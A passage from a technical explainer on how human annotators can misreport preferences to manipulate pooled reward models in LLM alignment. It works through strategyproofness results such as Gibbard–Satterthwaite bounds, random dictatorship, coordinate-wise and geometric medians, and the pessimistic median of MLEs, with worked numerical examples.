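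Annotators who choose their labels directly can reach the noise-free limit themselves by always picking the answer they prefer. In the earlier example, 70% of the population prefer B by 0.2 and 30% prefer A by 0.8, with β = 10. Honest labels favour A 38% of the time. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A's share falls to 30%, because the majority no longer choose A by mistake and the minority almost never chose B anyway. This benefits the majority, but it removes the only sign that their preference was weak. Whether it is dishonest is debatable, because an annotator who is careful enough never to slip produces the same labels.

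Noise-free labels protect pooled training from manipulation only if the deployed system chooses at random between two answers. If it always gives the response with the highest fitted reward and three or more responses compete, annotators still have an incentive to misreport. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pooled reward model then ranks responses by Borda count. An annotator can therefore help a favourite by labelling its closest rival as worse than responses they actually like less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that annotators can also shape the result if they can choose which comparisons to provide.

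### Why exact strategyproofness can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k. They do this by turning an election into a labelling problem and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

The theorem concerns voting rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can gain by giving a false ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win.

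An election among at least four candidates can be translated into this setting. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so an annotator's weights can give the responses any rewards. Each voter becomes an annotator who gives a reward of 1 to their first choice, slightly less than 1 to their second, and close to zero to the rest, in the order they rank them. We assume for now that the developer has enough labels to know every reported parameter exactly and must give a single response.

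Suppose that some strategyproof method keeps its suboptimality below (k − 1)/k by a fixed margin. We can turn it into a voting rule by applying it to these annotators and electing the response it picks. This rule is also strategyproof, because a voter who gained from a false ranking would correspond to an annotator who gained from reporting a false parameter.

At least three candidates must be able to win under this rule. If only two could, there could be an election in which everyone ranked the same two other candidates first and second. The winner would then be worth almost nothing to anyone, and the suboptimality would be close to 1. That contradicts the assumption about the method, so the theorem applies and the rule is a dictatorship.

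A dictatorship also contradicts the assumption. Here are the rewards in an election with five voters and a gap of 0.01 between first and second choices.

| Response | Annotator 1 | Each of annotators 2 to 5 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.794 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

If annotator 1 is the dictator, everyone gets A. The suboptimality is 0.798, and it approaches (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 as the gap shrinks, while the welfare achieved approaches 1/5 of the best possible. The same argument works for any other dictator, so no strategyproof method can guarantee a suboptimality that is below (k − 1)/k by a fixed margin, or more than 1/k of the best welfare.

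Annotator 1 would lose only 0.01 by accepting B, and each of the other four would gain 1. But a developer who chose B for this reason would have to rely on annotator 1's report of how much A matters to them, and annotator 1 could exaggerate it.

The bound worsens as the pool grows, from 0.5 with two annotators to 0.99 with 100. It applies to the worst-case set of preferences, so it does not imply that recruiting more annotators makes typical results worse.

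The argument is less secure for randomised policies. In the March 2025 preprint, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on another theorem of Gibbard's, under which a strategyproof lottery based on rankings must be a mixture of dictatorships and "duples", rules that can only choose between two fixed responses. They give each of the k annotators a different favourite but the same second choice, drawn from a long list of responses. Dictatorships never pick the shared second choice, and duples can cover only a few responses on the list. The mixture therefore almost always gives a response that one annotator loves and the rest consider nearly worthless, and average welfare is again about 1/k.

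However, the theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of rewards that fits a ranking, while the proof translates each ranking into only one set of rewards. Other lotteries are strategyproof for those rewards. For instance, a lottery could give one vote to each of an annotator's top two responses and multiply a response's odds by 100 for every vote. Annotators who value their top two almost equally and the rest at almost nothing can only lose by moving a vote elsewhere, provided the remaining differences are small enough. This lottery would nearly always pick the shared second choice. It is not strategyproof for other rewards, so it does not refute the bound, but the proof needs a further step to exclude such rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all strategyproof lotteries for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem.

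### Which restrictions escape the theorem

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the theorem also applies to voting rules learned by a neural network, so using a more flexible model does not rule out manipulation. Developers can still measure how often manipulation succeeds on realistic preferences and train the rule to make success rarer. This may be enough in practice, but it gives no guarantee.

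Reducing the labels to majority verdicts doesn't prevent manipulation either. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this before fitting a reward model. The fitted model then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This rule still chooses one winner from many candidates, and no single annotator dictates the result, so the theorem implies that an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting.

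With only two responses, the theorem does not apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof. But a strategyproof rule for two responses cannot take account of how strongly anyone prefers one of them, because if a stronger report made a response more likely, everyone who favoured it would send the strongest report allowed. A majority vote therefore avoids a dictator but can still lose nearly all the welfare. For example, when four people prefer B by 0.01 and one prefers A by 1, the majority vote gives B, although A is better on average by 0.192.

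Restricting preferences or the available policies can also prevent manipulation. If the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point, the developer can choose the median ideal point. A similar method works for several features if the developer can set each one independently, as the next section explains. That isn't possible in the election above, because a policy that gives response A more often has to give some other response less often.

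The theorem concerns exact strategyproofness. A developer who tolerates a small gain ε from misreporting may be able to avoid the worst losses. In the table with five annotators, annotator 1 can gain at most 0.01 when the policy gives B, so choosing B would be acceptable at ε = 0.01.

### Voting on each question

The two-answer setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues allows more strategyproof methods than the election does. They begin with a general test that builds on earlier work in economics. The test holds everyone else's reports fixed and considers all the outcomes that an annotator could bring about by changing their own. A method is strategyproof exactly when the honest report always gives that annotator their favourite of these outcomes. The example with parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1) fails the test because the first annotator can bring about either A or B and prefers B, but gets A by being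 honest.

A family of methods called voting by issues passes the test. The developer treats each question as a separate issue. The sign of an annotator's reward difference between the two answers counts as that person's vote, and a rule for the question turns the votes into a probability of giving the first answer. The rule must meet two conditions:

- An extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely.
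- If everyone votes for the same answer, the system always gives it.

A simple majority qualifies, and so does a rule under which one answer needs two-thirds of the votes. Different questions can have different rules.

An annotator's total welfare is a sum over questions, and their report affects each term only through their vote on that question. Voting for the answer they prefer can only increase that term. Reporting the true parameter produces all of these votes at once, so no false parameter can do better. In the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two votes cancel and a fair coin decides the answer. The first annotator gains nothing by reporting (1, −1), because their vote stays the same. However, voting lowers average welfare from 0.5 to 0.4375.

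Linear rewards alone would not be enough for this, since the election used them too. The method also needs every question to have only two answers and the developer to settle each question separately. If a prompt has three candidate responses, majority votes on the pairs can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The developer then needs another rule to pick a winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

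The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows each reported parameter, but real developers estimate these parameters from noisy labels. Suppose an annotator prefers one answer by 1 and labels that pair five times, and the developer counts the majority of those labels as the vote. This vote matches the annotator's true preference 88% of the time. Doubling their weights raises this to 99%, so the annotator can again gain by exaggerating. Collecting more comparisons from each annotator reduces the problem. With ten thousand labels for a pair, an honest annotator's vote would almost certainly be correct, leaving almost nothing to gain from exaggerating.

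### Letting a random annotator decide

Under random dictatorship, the developer picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. It is a special case of voting by issues in which an answer's probability equals its share of the votes. Annotators have no reason to lie, because their reports matter only if they are chosen, and a truthful report then gets them their favourite policy. Some annotators may be more likely to be chosen than others, but the developer must fix these probabilities before seeing the reports.

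Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one set of weights can give every annotator the same expected welfare as the lottery, or arbitrarily close to it, so the developer does not need a separate model for each person. The single model picks its answers at random, with more even probabilities where people disagree and more lopsided ones where they agree. Pooled training converges to the same result when labels are noise-free and every annotator provides the same share of the labels on every question, so the population that hid its lapses was converging to random dictatorship.

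In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible improvement in welfare over a coin toss. This happens when a few people feel strongly and most others weakly want the opposite, as in the 70/30 population. There, always giving A improves average welfare by 0.05 over a coin toss. Random dictatorship gives A only 30% of the time, so average welfare is 0.02 lower than with a coin toss.

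This seems to conflict with the fraction 1/k in the bound of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two results measure welfare from different zero points. If no reward is negative and each annotator has an equal chance of deciding, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best average welfare, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting the response they value most. In the 70/30 population, suppose everyone gives their less-preferred response a reward of zero. A then has an average reward of 0.24 and B has 0.14, and random dictatorship achieves 0.17, or 71% of the best. This is worse than a coin toss but looks tolerable as a fraction of the best. Measured this way, no strategyproof method that gives a single response can offer a better worst-case guarantee than 1/k.

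Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on real preferences from four datasets, giving every participant an equal chance of deciding. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. For the second, Community Alignment, they used 2,387 annotators and 15 features. In the third, 19 people involved in a food charity chose which organisation should receive a donation. The fourth, Moral Machine, is a large online survey about whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each person's choices and assumed the system would face the same questions as those in the data. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favour each answer, averaged over questions.

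| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are expressed as shares of the best possible improvement over a coin toss. They are substantial but far from the worst case, and smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, most people wanted the same things and differed mainly in how much weight they gave each.

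If every question had the same welfare at stake and the majority always favoured the better answer, the loss would be one minus the margin, or 34% for the kidney data. The measured loss is smaller in all four datasets, so people must agree more on the questions where more is at stake. Random dictatorship fails badly when they agree less on those questions.

Errors in the fitted rewards may inflate some of these losses. The linear rewards predicted 88% of held-out choices in the kidney data but only 60% in Moral Machine, so some of the apparent disagreement in Moral Machine may be noise in the estimates. Averaging over people would cancel much of that noise, but random dictatorship keeps the errors in each person's estimate. The assumption of linear rewards seems to matter less. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, deploying the best linear policy reduced welfare by at most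 4%.

The figures also apply to only one strategyproof method, random dictatorship, which gives the worse answer some of the time whenever anyone prefers it. A majority vote on each question would lose nothing wherever the majority favours the better answer. It could therefore lose much less on data like these, though it would leave people who are often in the minority with less welfare. Random dictatorship spreads welfare more evenly. When choices were nearly deterministic, it produced smaller differences in welfare between people than pooled training or the policy with the highest average welfare, but some Community Alignment annotators were still worse off than under a coin toss.

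## Why a median resists exaggerated reports

An annotator can pull an average toward their own preference by exaggerating, because every change to a report moves the average. A median stays the same when a report above it moves higher or a report below it moves lower, so an annotator on either side gains nothing by exaggerating.

### One dimension

Suppose five annotators are deciding how long an assistant's answers should be, and their ideal lengths are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 sentences. The mean is 5 and the median is 4. Under the mean, the annotator who wants 7 can get exactly 7 by reporting 17, because the five reports add up to 35. With k annotators, any one of them can move the mean by any amount by changing their own report by k times that amount.

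Under the median, reporting 17 instead of 7 doesn't change the result, because 4 is still the middle value. This annotator can change the result only by reporting less than 4, which would make the answers even shorter. The other four reports (1, 2, 4 and 11) keep the median between 2 and 4 whatever this annotator reports. An honest report of 7 gives 4, the closest to 7 that this annotator can get.

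The argument requires only single-peaked preferences. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) defines these as preferences in which each person has one ideal point and prefers the nearer of two options on the same side of it. The definition does not restrict how a person compares options on opposite sides, so someone may mind answers that are too long much more than answers that are too short.

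Moulin proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) that medians are essentially the only rules with this protection. He considered rules that ask people only for their ideal points, treat everyone alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Every such rule that is strategyproof takes the median of the k reports and k − 1 fixed ballots. Barberà calls these fixed ballots phantom voters in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*.

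The positions of the phantoms determine the rule. With five annotators there are four phantoms. If two are at the lowest possible length and two at the highest, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If all four are at the lowest length, the result is the shortest of the five ideals. If all four are at 5 sentences, the length stays at 5 unless the annotators all want longer answers or all want shorter ones.

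Another way to describe these rules is to specify which groups of annotators are large enough to push the result past a given level. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the two descriptions. With four phantoms at 5, the length rises above 5 only if all five annotators want more than 5, but a single annotator who wants at least 5 can stop it from falling below 5.

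### An even number of annotators

When k is even, there are two middle values, and the median is usually taken as their average, so an annotator can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose two annotators report their weights on a feature, and the policy raises the feature if the median weight is positive and lowers it if the median is negative. Their true weights are −1 and 0.5. If both report truthfully, the median is −0.25 and the policy lowers the feature. If the second annotator reports 2 instead, the median is 0.5 and the policy raises the feature, as that annotator wanted.

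The developer can prevent this by always using the lower of the two middle values, or always the upper. With reports of −1 and 0.5, the lower value is −1, and it stays there however far the second annotator raises their report. In Moulin's terms, the lower-value rule has one more phantom at the bottom than at the top. The drawback of either rule is that an even split always goes the same way. Weymark notes that Duncan Black, an early theorist of median voting, instead let one person break ties. This has the same effect as counting that person's report twice, so it is also strategyproof, but it doesn't treat everyone alike.

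Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians of reward parameters, and their proof relies on the median equalling one of the reports. The proof therefore needs an odd k or a fixed choice between the two middle values.

### Several features at once

Moulin called extending his result to two dimensions a difficult problem. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extended it to any number of features. Their theorem applies when the options form a box, meaning every combination of feature levels within the allowed ranges is available.

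The theorem also requires a version of single-peakedness for several features. A person must prefer one option to another if, on every feature, it lies between the other option and the person's ideal or matches one of them, and it is closer to the ideal on at least one feature. The theorem states that a rule under which any option can win is strategyproof exactly when it sets each feature separately by a generalized median, which is either a median with phantoms or a variant that can treat people unequally.

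The rule may differ from one feature to the next. In one of Barberà's examples with three people, the result for the first feature is the ordinary median of their reports, and the result for the second is the lower of the first two people's reports, whatever the third person reports. If they report (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 4), the result is (2, 1).

Linear rewards meet the requirement when the options form a box and no weight is zero. An annotator's ideal is then a corner of the box, with every feature they like at its highest level and every feature they dislike at its lowest. Moving any feature towards its level at that corner increases their reward.

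The theorem's other half, that only generalized medians are strategyproof, does not carry over to linear rewards. It applies when people can have any single-peaked preferences, but linear rewards allow far fewer, so other rules can also be strategyproof. One example is random dictatorship, which sets the average level of each feature in proportion to the votes for its two ends.

### The proof for known reward parameters

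Let zⱼ be the average level of feature j under a policy. The hyperrectangle assumption of Kleine Buening and colleagues is that the policies can reach every combination of levels with each zⱼ between a lower limit aⱼ and an upper limit bⱼ. An annotator's expected reward is

Jᵢ = θᵢ₁z₁ + … + θᵢ_d z_d.

Suppose the developer knows every reported parameter exactly. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the annotators' weights. Together these medians form the coordinate-wise median μ. The developer then chooses the policy with the highest value of

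μ₁z₁ + … + μ_d z_d.

Since the policy can set each feature separately, it sets feature j to its highest level if μⱼ is positive and to its lowest level if μⱼ is negative. The size of μⱼ makes no difference. If μⱼ is zero, the policy follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the lowest level.

An annotator with a positive weight on feature j cannot gain by misreporting that weight. If the median under honest reports is positive, the feature is already at the level they want. If it is negative, more than half of the reports are negative, all from other people. Those reports remain a majority whatever this annotator reports, so the median stays negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative weight. As with voting on questions, honesty is best for every term of the sum, so it is best for the total.

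The table shows a feature that can range from −1 to 1. The first annotator has a true weight of 2 and considers reporting 4.

| Reported weights | Mean | Level chosen from the mean | Median | Level chosen from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −0.5, −1, −3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4, 1, −0.5, −1, −3 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the mean, the lie increases the first annotator's reward from −2 to 2. With the median, it changes nothing.

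In effect, the developer takes a majority vote on each feature, so an annotator whose choices are more consistent, and whose estimated weights are therefore larger, has no more influence than anyone else. The median is exactly strategyproof only when the parameters are known, because errors in estimating them can flip a sign. It also ignores the size of the weights, so it can differ from the mean, which determines average welfare.

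With several features, annotators can still gain by coordinating. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the median resists manipulation by groups in one dimension, but the coordinate-wise median does not in several. Suppose three annotators each give a different feature a weight of 1 and the other two features weights of −0.1, and every feature ranges from −1 to 1. The median weight on each feature is −0.1, so the policy sets all three features to −1, and each annotator gets a reward of −0.8. If the first two agree to report positive weights on each other's favourite feature, they each get 1, while the third annotator's reward falls to −1.2.

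Honest reporting also gives this group a poor result. Every annotator gets −0.8, but would get 0.8 if all three features were set to 1. A strategyproof median can therefore choose a policy that everyone likes less than another available one. In one dimension, Moulin's conditions prevent this.

### What the box assumption demands

A box with d features has 2ᵈ corners, and the policy class must be able to reach all of them. If there is only one prompt, each corner requires a response with exactly those features, so 12 features require 4,096 responses. With 12 prompts, one for each feature, and two responses to each prompt that differ only in that feature, 24 responses are enough.

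However, the feature levels a policy can reach across all prompts form a box only if the levels it can reach on each prompt also form a box, though some features may be fixed on a given prompt. A single prompt that forces a trade-off between two features breaks this assumption. Such trade-offs are common. For example, the memory study described earlier used the number of headings and the relative length of an answer as features, and an answer of one sentence can't have ten headings.

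The election used to prove the lower bound of Kleine Buening and colleagues also lacks a box, because giving one response more often means giving another less often. The median's guarantee therefore doesn't contradict that bound.

In the two-answer setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each question contributes a line segment of possible feature averages, and the sum of these segments is a zonotope. The zonotope is a box aligned with the feature axes only if the two answers to every question differ in a single feature. The developer can still decide each question separately, so voting on questions is strategyproof even where voting on features is not. This is why Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their rules as an analogue of generalized medians.

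The proof also assumes that the developer maximises the median reward without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, the size of the median matters again. Suppose a prompt has two responses with feature levels of 1 and −1, the starting model gives each half the time, and the penalty parameter η is 1. Three annotators have weights of −1, 0.5 and 2. The median is 0.5, and the best penalised policy has an average feature level of 0.46. If the middle annotator reports a weight of 2, the median becomes 2 and the average level rises to 0.96. That annotator's expected reward rises from 0.23 to 0.48. Since developers normally use such a penalty, this limitation matters in practice even when the features can vary independently.

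### How trade-offs between features allow manipulation

The two responses from the earlier manipulation example, A with features (1/2, 1/2) and B with features (3/4, 0), show what happens without a box. A policy can only mix A and B, so raising the first feature lowers the second. Suppose three annotators have the parameters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1.6).

| First annotator's report | Coordinate-wise median | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
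|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| (3, 0), exaggerated | (3, 1) | 2 | 2.25 | B |

The exaggeration increases the first annotator's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces average welfare from 1.1 to 1.0. It changes no signs, but the choice now depends on the ratio of the two medians. The first annotator's report on the first feature was the median, so the annotator could move that median as far as the next report, 3.

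*Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) studies which rules remain strategyproof when the options don't form a box. It assumes that people have single-peaked preferences and that their ideal points are among the available options. If the set of options has the full number of dimensions and every option can win, any strategyproof rule must still be a generalized median, and its rules for the separate features must together always produce an available option. Some shapes of the option set allow only rules that give certain people a great deal of power, but almost all let the developer choose a rule without a dictator.

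El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which the medians of separate features don't combine into a valid option. Three people divide a budget among three uses, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the whole budget unspent. A developer who takes the median of reward parameters avoids this problem, because the final step chooses among policies that exist. But that step also let the first annotator manipulate the choice between A and B.

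### The choice of axes

The coordinate-wise median depends on how the developer describes the responses. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, study voters who each want the result to be as close as possible to their ideal point in straight-line distance. Majority voting on each issue produces the coordinate-wise median. The paper shows that a suitable rotation of the axes, which changes the issues on the ballot, can improve welfare. Under weak conditions, voting on the original issues is not optimal if people's positions on them are independent.

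With linear rewards, changing the axes can also reverse the policy. Suppose detail and formality can each range from −1 to 1, and three annotators give them weights of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1). The median is (−1, −1), so the policy sets both features to −1. The developer could instead describe each response by detail plus formality and detail minus formality. The same preferences then have weights of (1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 0), whose median is (1, 0). The policy now maximizes the sum by setting both original features to 1. This is the best policy for average welfare, because the average weight on each original feature is 1/3.

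But with the new axes, the median is no longer guaranteed to resist manipulation. The sum can be at its highest only when the difference is zero, so the available combinations of sum and difference form a diamond, not a box. The third annotator can raise their reward from −2 to 0 by reporting (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 0), because the median then becomes (1, 2), which leads to high detail and low formality.

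Features such as length and number of headings have a natural set of axes, but features from inside a language model may not. Rotating those features and their weights together leaves every reward unchanged, so the labels provide no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. The coordinate-wise median could then depend on an arbitrary detail of how the network represents text.

### The geometric median

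The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total straight-line distance to the annotators' reports. It doesn't depend on how the axes are rotated, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Each annotator in effect pulls the result towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. A minority of annotators therefore can't drag it arbitrarily far, even if they work together, whereas one annotator can put the mean anywhere.

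El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own target vector. They measure the gain from lying by dividing the result's distance from the target under an honest report by its distance under the best lie. A ratio of 1 means lying doesn't help.

With three annotators in two dimensions, the ratio can reach about 1.15. Suppose one report is so far to the right that it always pulls the result in that direction. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the second annotator's pull also has a fixed direction, and the result must lie on a line through their report. When the third annotator is honest, the direction from the result to their target meets this line at 60 degrees. By reporting a different point, they can move the result along the line to the point nearest their target. The distance under honest reporting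 is 1/sin 60°, or about 1.15, times this shortest distance.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that the ratio has no upper limit in the worst case. In their construction, the other annotators' reports lie almost on a line. One more annotator can then move the result easily along the line but hardly at all away from it, so the results that annotator can reach form a very flat ellipse. An honest report moves the result to a point on the ellipse's edge that may be much further from the annotator's target than the nearest point on the edge. The annotator does better to report something closer to the line. A large gain requires the target to be in a very precise position, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider such strong incentives unlikely in practice. They also warn that these lies move the reports even closer to a line, which increases the next annotator's incentive to lie.

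### Why the shape of the distribution matters

The outlook is better when many annotators' reports come independently from one smooth distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with enough annotators, the ratio is very unlikely to exceed a limit that depends on the distribution by more than a small margin. The limit depends on how quickly the average distance to the reports increases around the geometric median. If this curvature is the same in every direction, the set of reachable results is nearly round and lying gains almost nothing. In two dimensions, if the largest curvature is Λ times the smallest, the limit is

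(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ).

In more dimensions, the limit is at least this large and at most Λ. The proof covers five or more dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the effect of shape.

| Reports in two dimensions | Curvature ratio Λ | Limit on the ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Equally spread in all directions | 1 | 1 |
| Normal distribution, 2 times as wide as it is high | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Normal distribution, 10 times as wide | 2.7 | 1.13 |
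| Normal distribution, 40 times as wide | 4.1 | 1.26 |
| Two equal camps, 10 to the left and right of the centre, with a vertical spread of 1 | about 100 | about 5 |

The two camps are about as elongated as the second normal distribution, yet they allow a much larger gain. A normal distribution has many reports near its centre, which hold the result in place in every direction. Two distant camps have almost no reports between them. When the result moves towards one camp, its total distance to that camp falls by almost as much as its total distance to the other rises, so one annotator can shift it a long way. Exaggeration is therefore a greater risk when annotators are polarised into camps than when they hold a wide range of opinions.

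El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation with 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional normal distribution and 5,000 strategic annotators who shared one target. The gain from lying grew as the distribution became more elongated, but it stayed below 20% even when the distribution was about 40 times as wide in one direction as in the other. The search for good lies was approximate, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher.

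The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying is higher if annotators care most about the direction on which they are polarised. With a curvature ratio of 9, an annotator who cares equally about both directions can get at most 1.7 times closer by lying. One who cares three times as much about the polarised direction can get at most 4.6 times closer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the space before taking the geometric median, which weakens the pulls along polarised directions. The right rescaling would remove the incentive to lie as the number of annotators tends to infinity, but they leave open whether it always exists and how to compute it.

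A weight vector close to the target can also give a poor policy. When the features can vary independently, so that their possible values form a box, the policy depends on the signs of the weights, and a tiny shift across zero can move a feature from one end of its range to the other. A limit on the ratio of distances therefore doesn't limit how much reward an annotator can gain. In this case the coordinate-wise median gives the stronger protection, because no single annotator can move a sign in their favour.

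## How much an annotator can gain against the pessimistic median

When a developer knows every annotator's weights and can set each feature separately, no annotator gains by exaggerating against a coordinate-wise median. But the developer can only estimate the weights from labels, and an estimate can have the wrong sign. Exaggerating makes that error less likely, which gives annotators a reason to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed an algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), to keep this incentive small.

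### The algorithm

The developer needs to know who gave each label. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate parameter vector to each annotator's n labels.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, as Zhu and colleagues do for one annotator. Its radius is of order √((d + log(k/δ))/n), which is large enough for all k sets to contain the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Pick one vector from each annotator's set and take their coordinate-wise median. The medians of all possible picks form the median set.
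4. Find each policy's lowest reward over the median set, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

With one feature, each confidence set is an interval, and the median set runs from the median of the lower ends to the median of the upper ends. Suppose three annotators have the intervals 0.2 to 0.6, −0.1 to 0.3 and −0.9 to −0.5. The median weight could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. If the policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1, the algorithm chooses 0, because any other value gives a negative reward for some weight in that range. It chooses 1 only when the whole range is positive, and −1 only when the whole range is negative.

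### Why noise rewards exaggeration

Suppose the compared responses always differ by 1 in this feature. One annotator is pivotal. The others are split evenly between clearly positive and clearly negative weights, so the sign of the pivotal annotator's weight decides the outcome. We start with a simpler rule that ignores the confidence sets and follows the sign of the median estimate.

Suppose the pivotal annotator's true weight is 0.05. If they label honestly, they pick the response with more of the feature 51% of the time. After 100 comparisons, their estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.2, four times the weight itself, so it has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Each error moves the feature from 1 to −1 and lowers the annotator's utility by 0.1. If they label as though their weight were 1, they pick the preferred response 73% of the time and the sign is almost always right.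 Exaggerating therefore raises their expected utility by about 0.04.

For a positive true weight θ, the gain is approximately

2θ × Φ(−θ√n / 2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Annotators with tiny weights often get the wrong sign but lose little from it, while annotators with large weights rarely get the wrong sign. The gain is largest at a weight of about 1.5/√n, where it is about 0.68/√n. That is 0.068 with 100 comparisons and 0.0068 with 10,000. The formula treats the estimate as normally distributed and uses the information in a label at a weight of zero, which is accurate for small weights. It also assumes that exaggeration removes every sign error.

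Pessimism strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. An honest annotator with a small weight usually has an interval that contains zero, so the algorithm sets the feature to 0. Exaggerating moves the whole interval above zero, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1. The table compares the two rules at n = 100, using 95% intervals of ±0.39 around the estimate.

| True weight | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign | Gain if the policy follows the estimate | Gain if the policy is pessimistic |
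|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 0.068 | 0.134 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.090 |

An annotator can gain at most about 2.05/√n under pessimism, three times the maximum under the simpler rule. The wider intervals needed to cover all k annotators at once would make the maximum gain even larger. Pessimism is meant to protect welfare when coverage is poor, but it also gives annotators a stronger incentive to exaggerate.

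### The general bound and its proof

For any number of features, the theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues bounds annotator i's gain from misreporting by

c κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant c includes the factor 1/γ from the single-annotator bound. The uniform coverage coefficient κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all policies, where z is a policy's average feature vector and Σᵢ describes the pairs that annotator i compared. The theorem assumes that the achievable values of z form a box. Strategyproofness concerns the expected gain, so a developer should also allow for the cases in which the confidence sets fail. These add at most δ times the largest possible gain.

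The March 2025 preprint proves the theorem in three cases.

**The developer knows all the weights.** The confidence sets are single points, the algorithm follows the ordinary median, and honesty is exactly optimal.

**The developer knows annotator i's weights but estimates the others'.** The preprint considers one feature at a time. If annotator i's weight is positive, reporting a larger one leaves the sign of the median unchanged, whatever the others' true weights are. Reporting a negative weight can only push the feature in the direction annotator i doesn't want. The preprint concludes that honest reporting is still optimal.

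**The developer estimates everyone's weights.** The benchmark is the policy from the previous case when annotator i is honest. If no report can give annotator i more reward than the benchmark does, their gain from lying is at most the reward they lose when the developer has to estimate their weights from honest labels.

To bound that loss, the preprint reuses the single-annotator argument for pessimism. If the confidence set contains the true θᵢ, the benchmark's lowest reward over the set is below its true reward by at most

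2 × radius × coverage coefficient of the benchmark.

The deployed policy's true reward is at least its lowest reward over the set. The preprint takes this lowest reward to be at least the benchmark's, because the algorithm chooses pessimistically. Annotator i's loss is then at most the amount above.

### A problem with several features

The last step doesn't follow, because the algorithm maximises the lowest reward under the median, not under annotator i's own weights. The argument also has a gap when only the others' weights are uncertain, because a confidence ellipsoid links the features and the policy therefore cannot always treat each one separately.

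Suppose there are two features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and three annotators. The developer knows that annotator 1 has weights (0.15, 1) and annotator 3 has weights (−1, −1). Annotator 2's confidence set is a circle of radius 0.1 around (0.3, 0.08).

| Annotator 1's report | First median weight | Second median weight | Feature levels chosen | Annotator 1's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 1), honest | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.18 | (1, 0) | 0.15 |
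| (1, 1), exaggerated | 0.20 to 0.40 | −0.02 to 0.18 | (1, 1) | 1.15 |

With an honest report, the second weight might be negative, so the pessimistic policy leaves the second feature at 0. With the exaggerated report, both medians come from annotator 2's circle. No point in the circle has both the lowest first weight and the lowest second weight, so the worst case for the two features together is milder than the two separate worst cases combined. The lowest reward is 0.20 at levels (1, 0) and 0.24 at (1, 1), so the algorithm raises the second feature.

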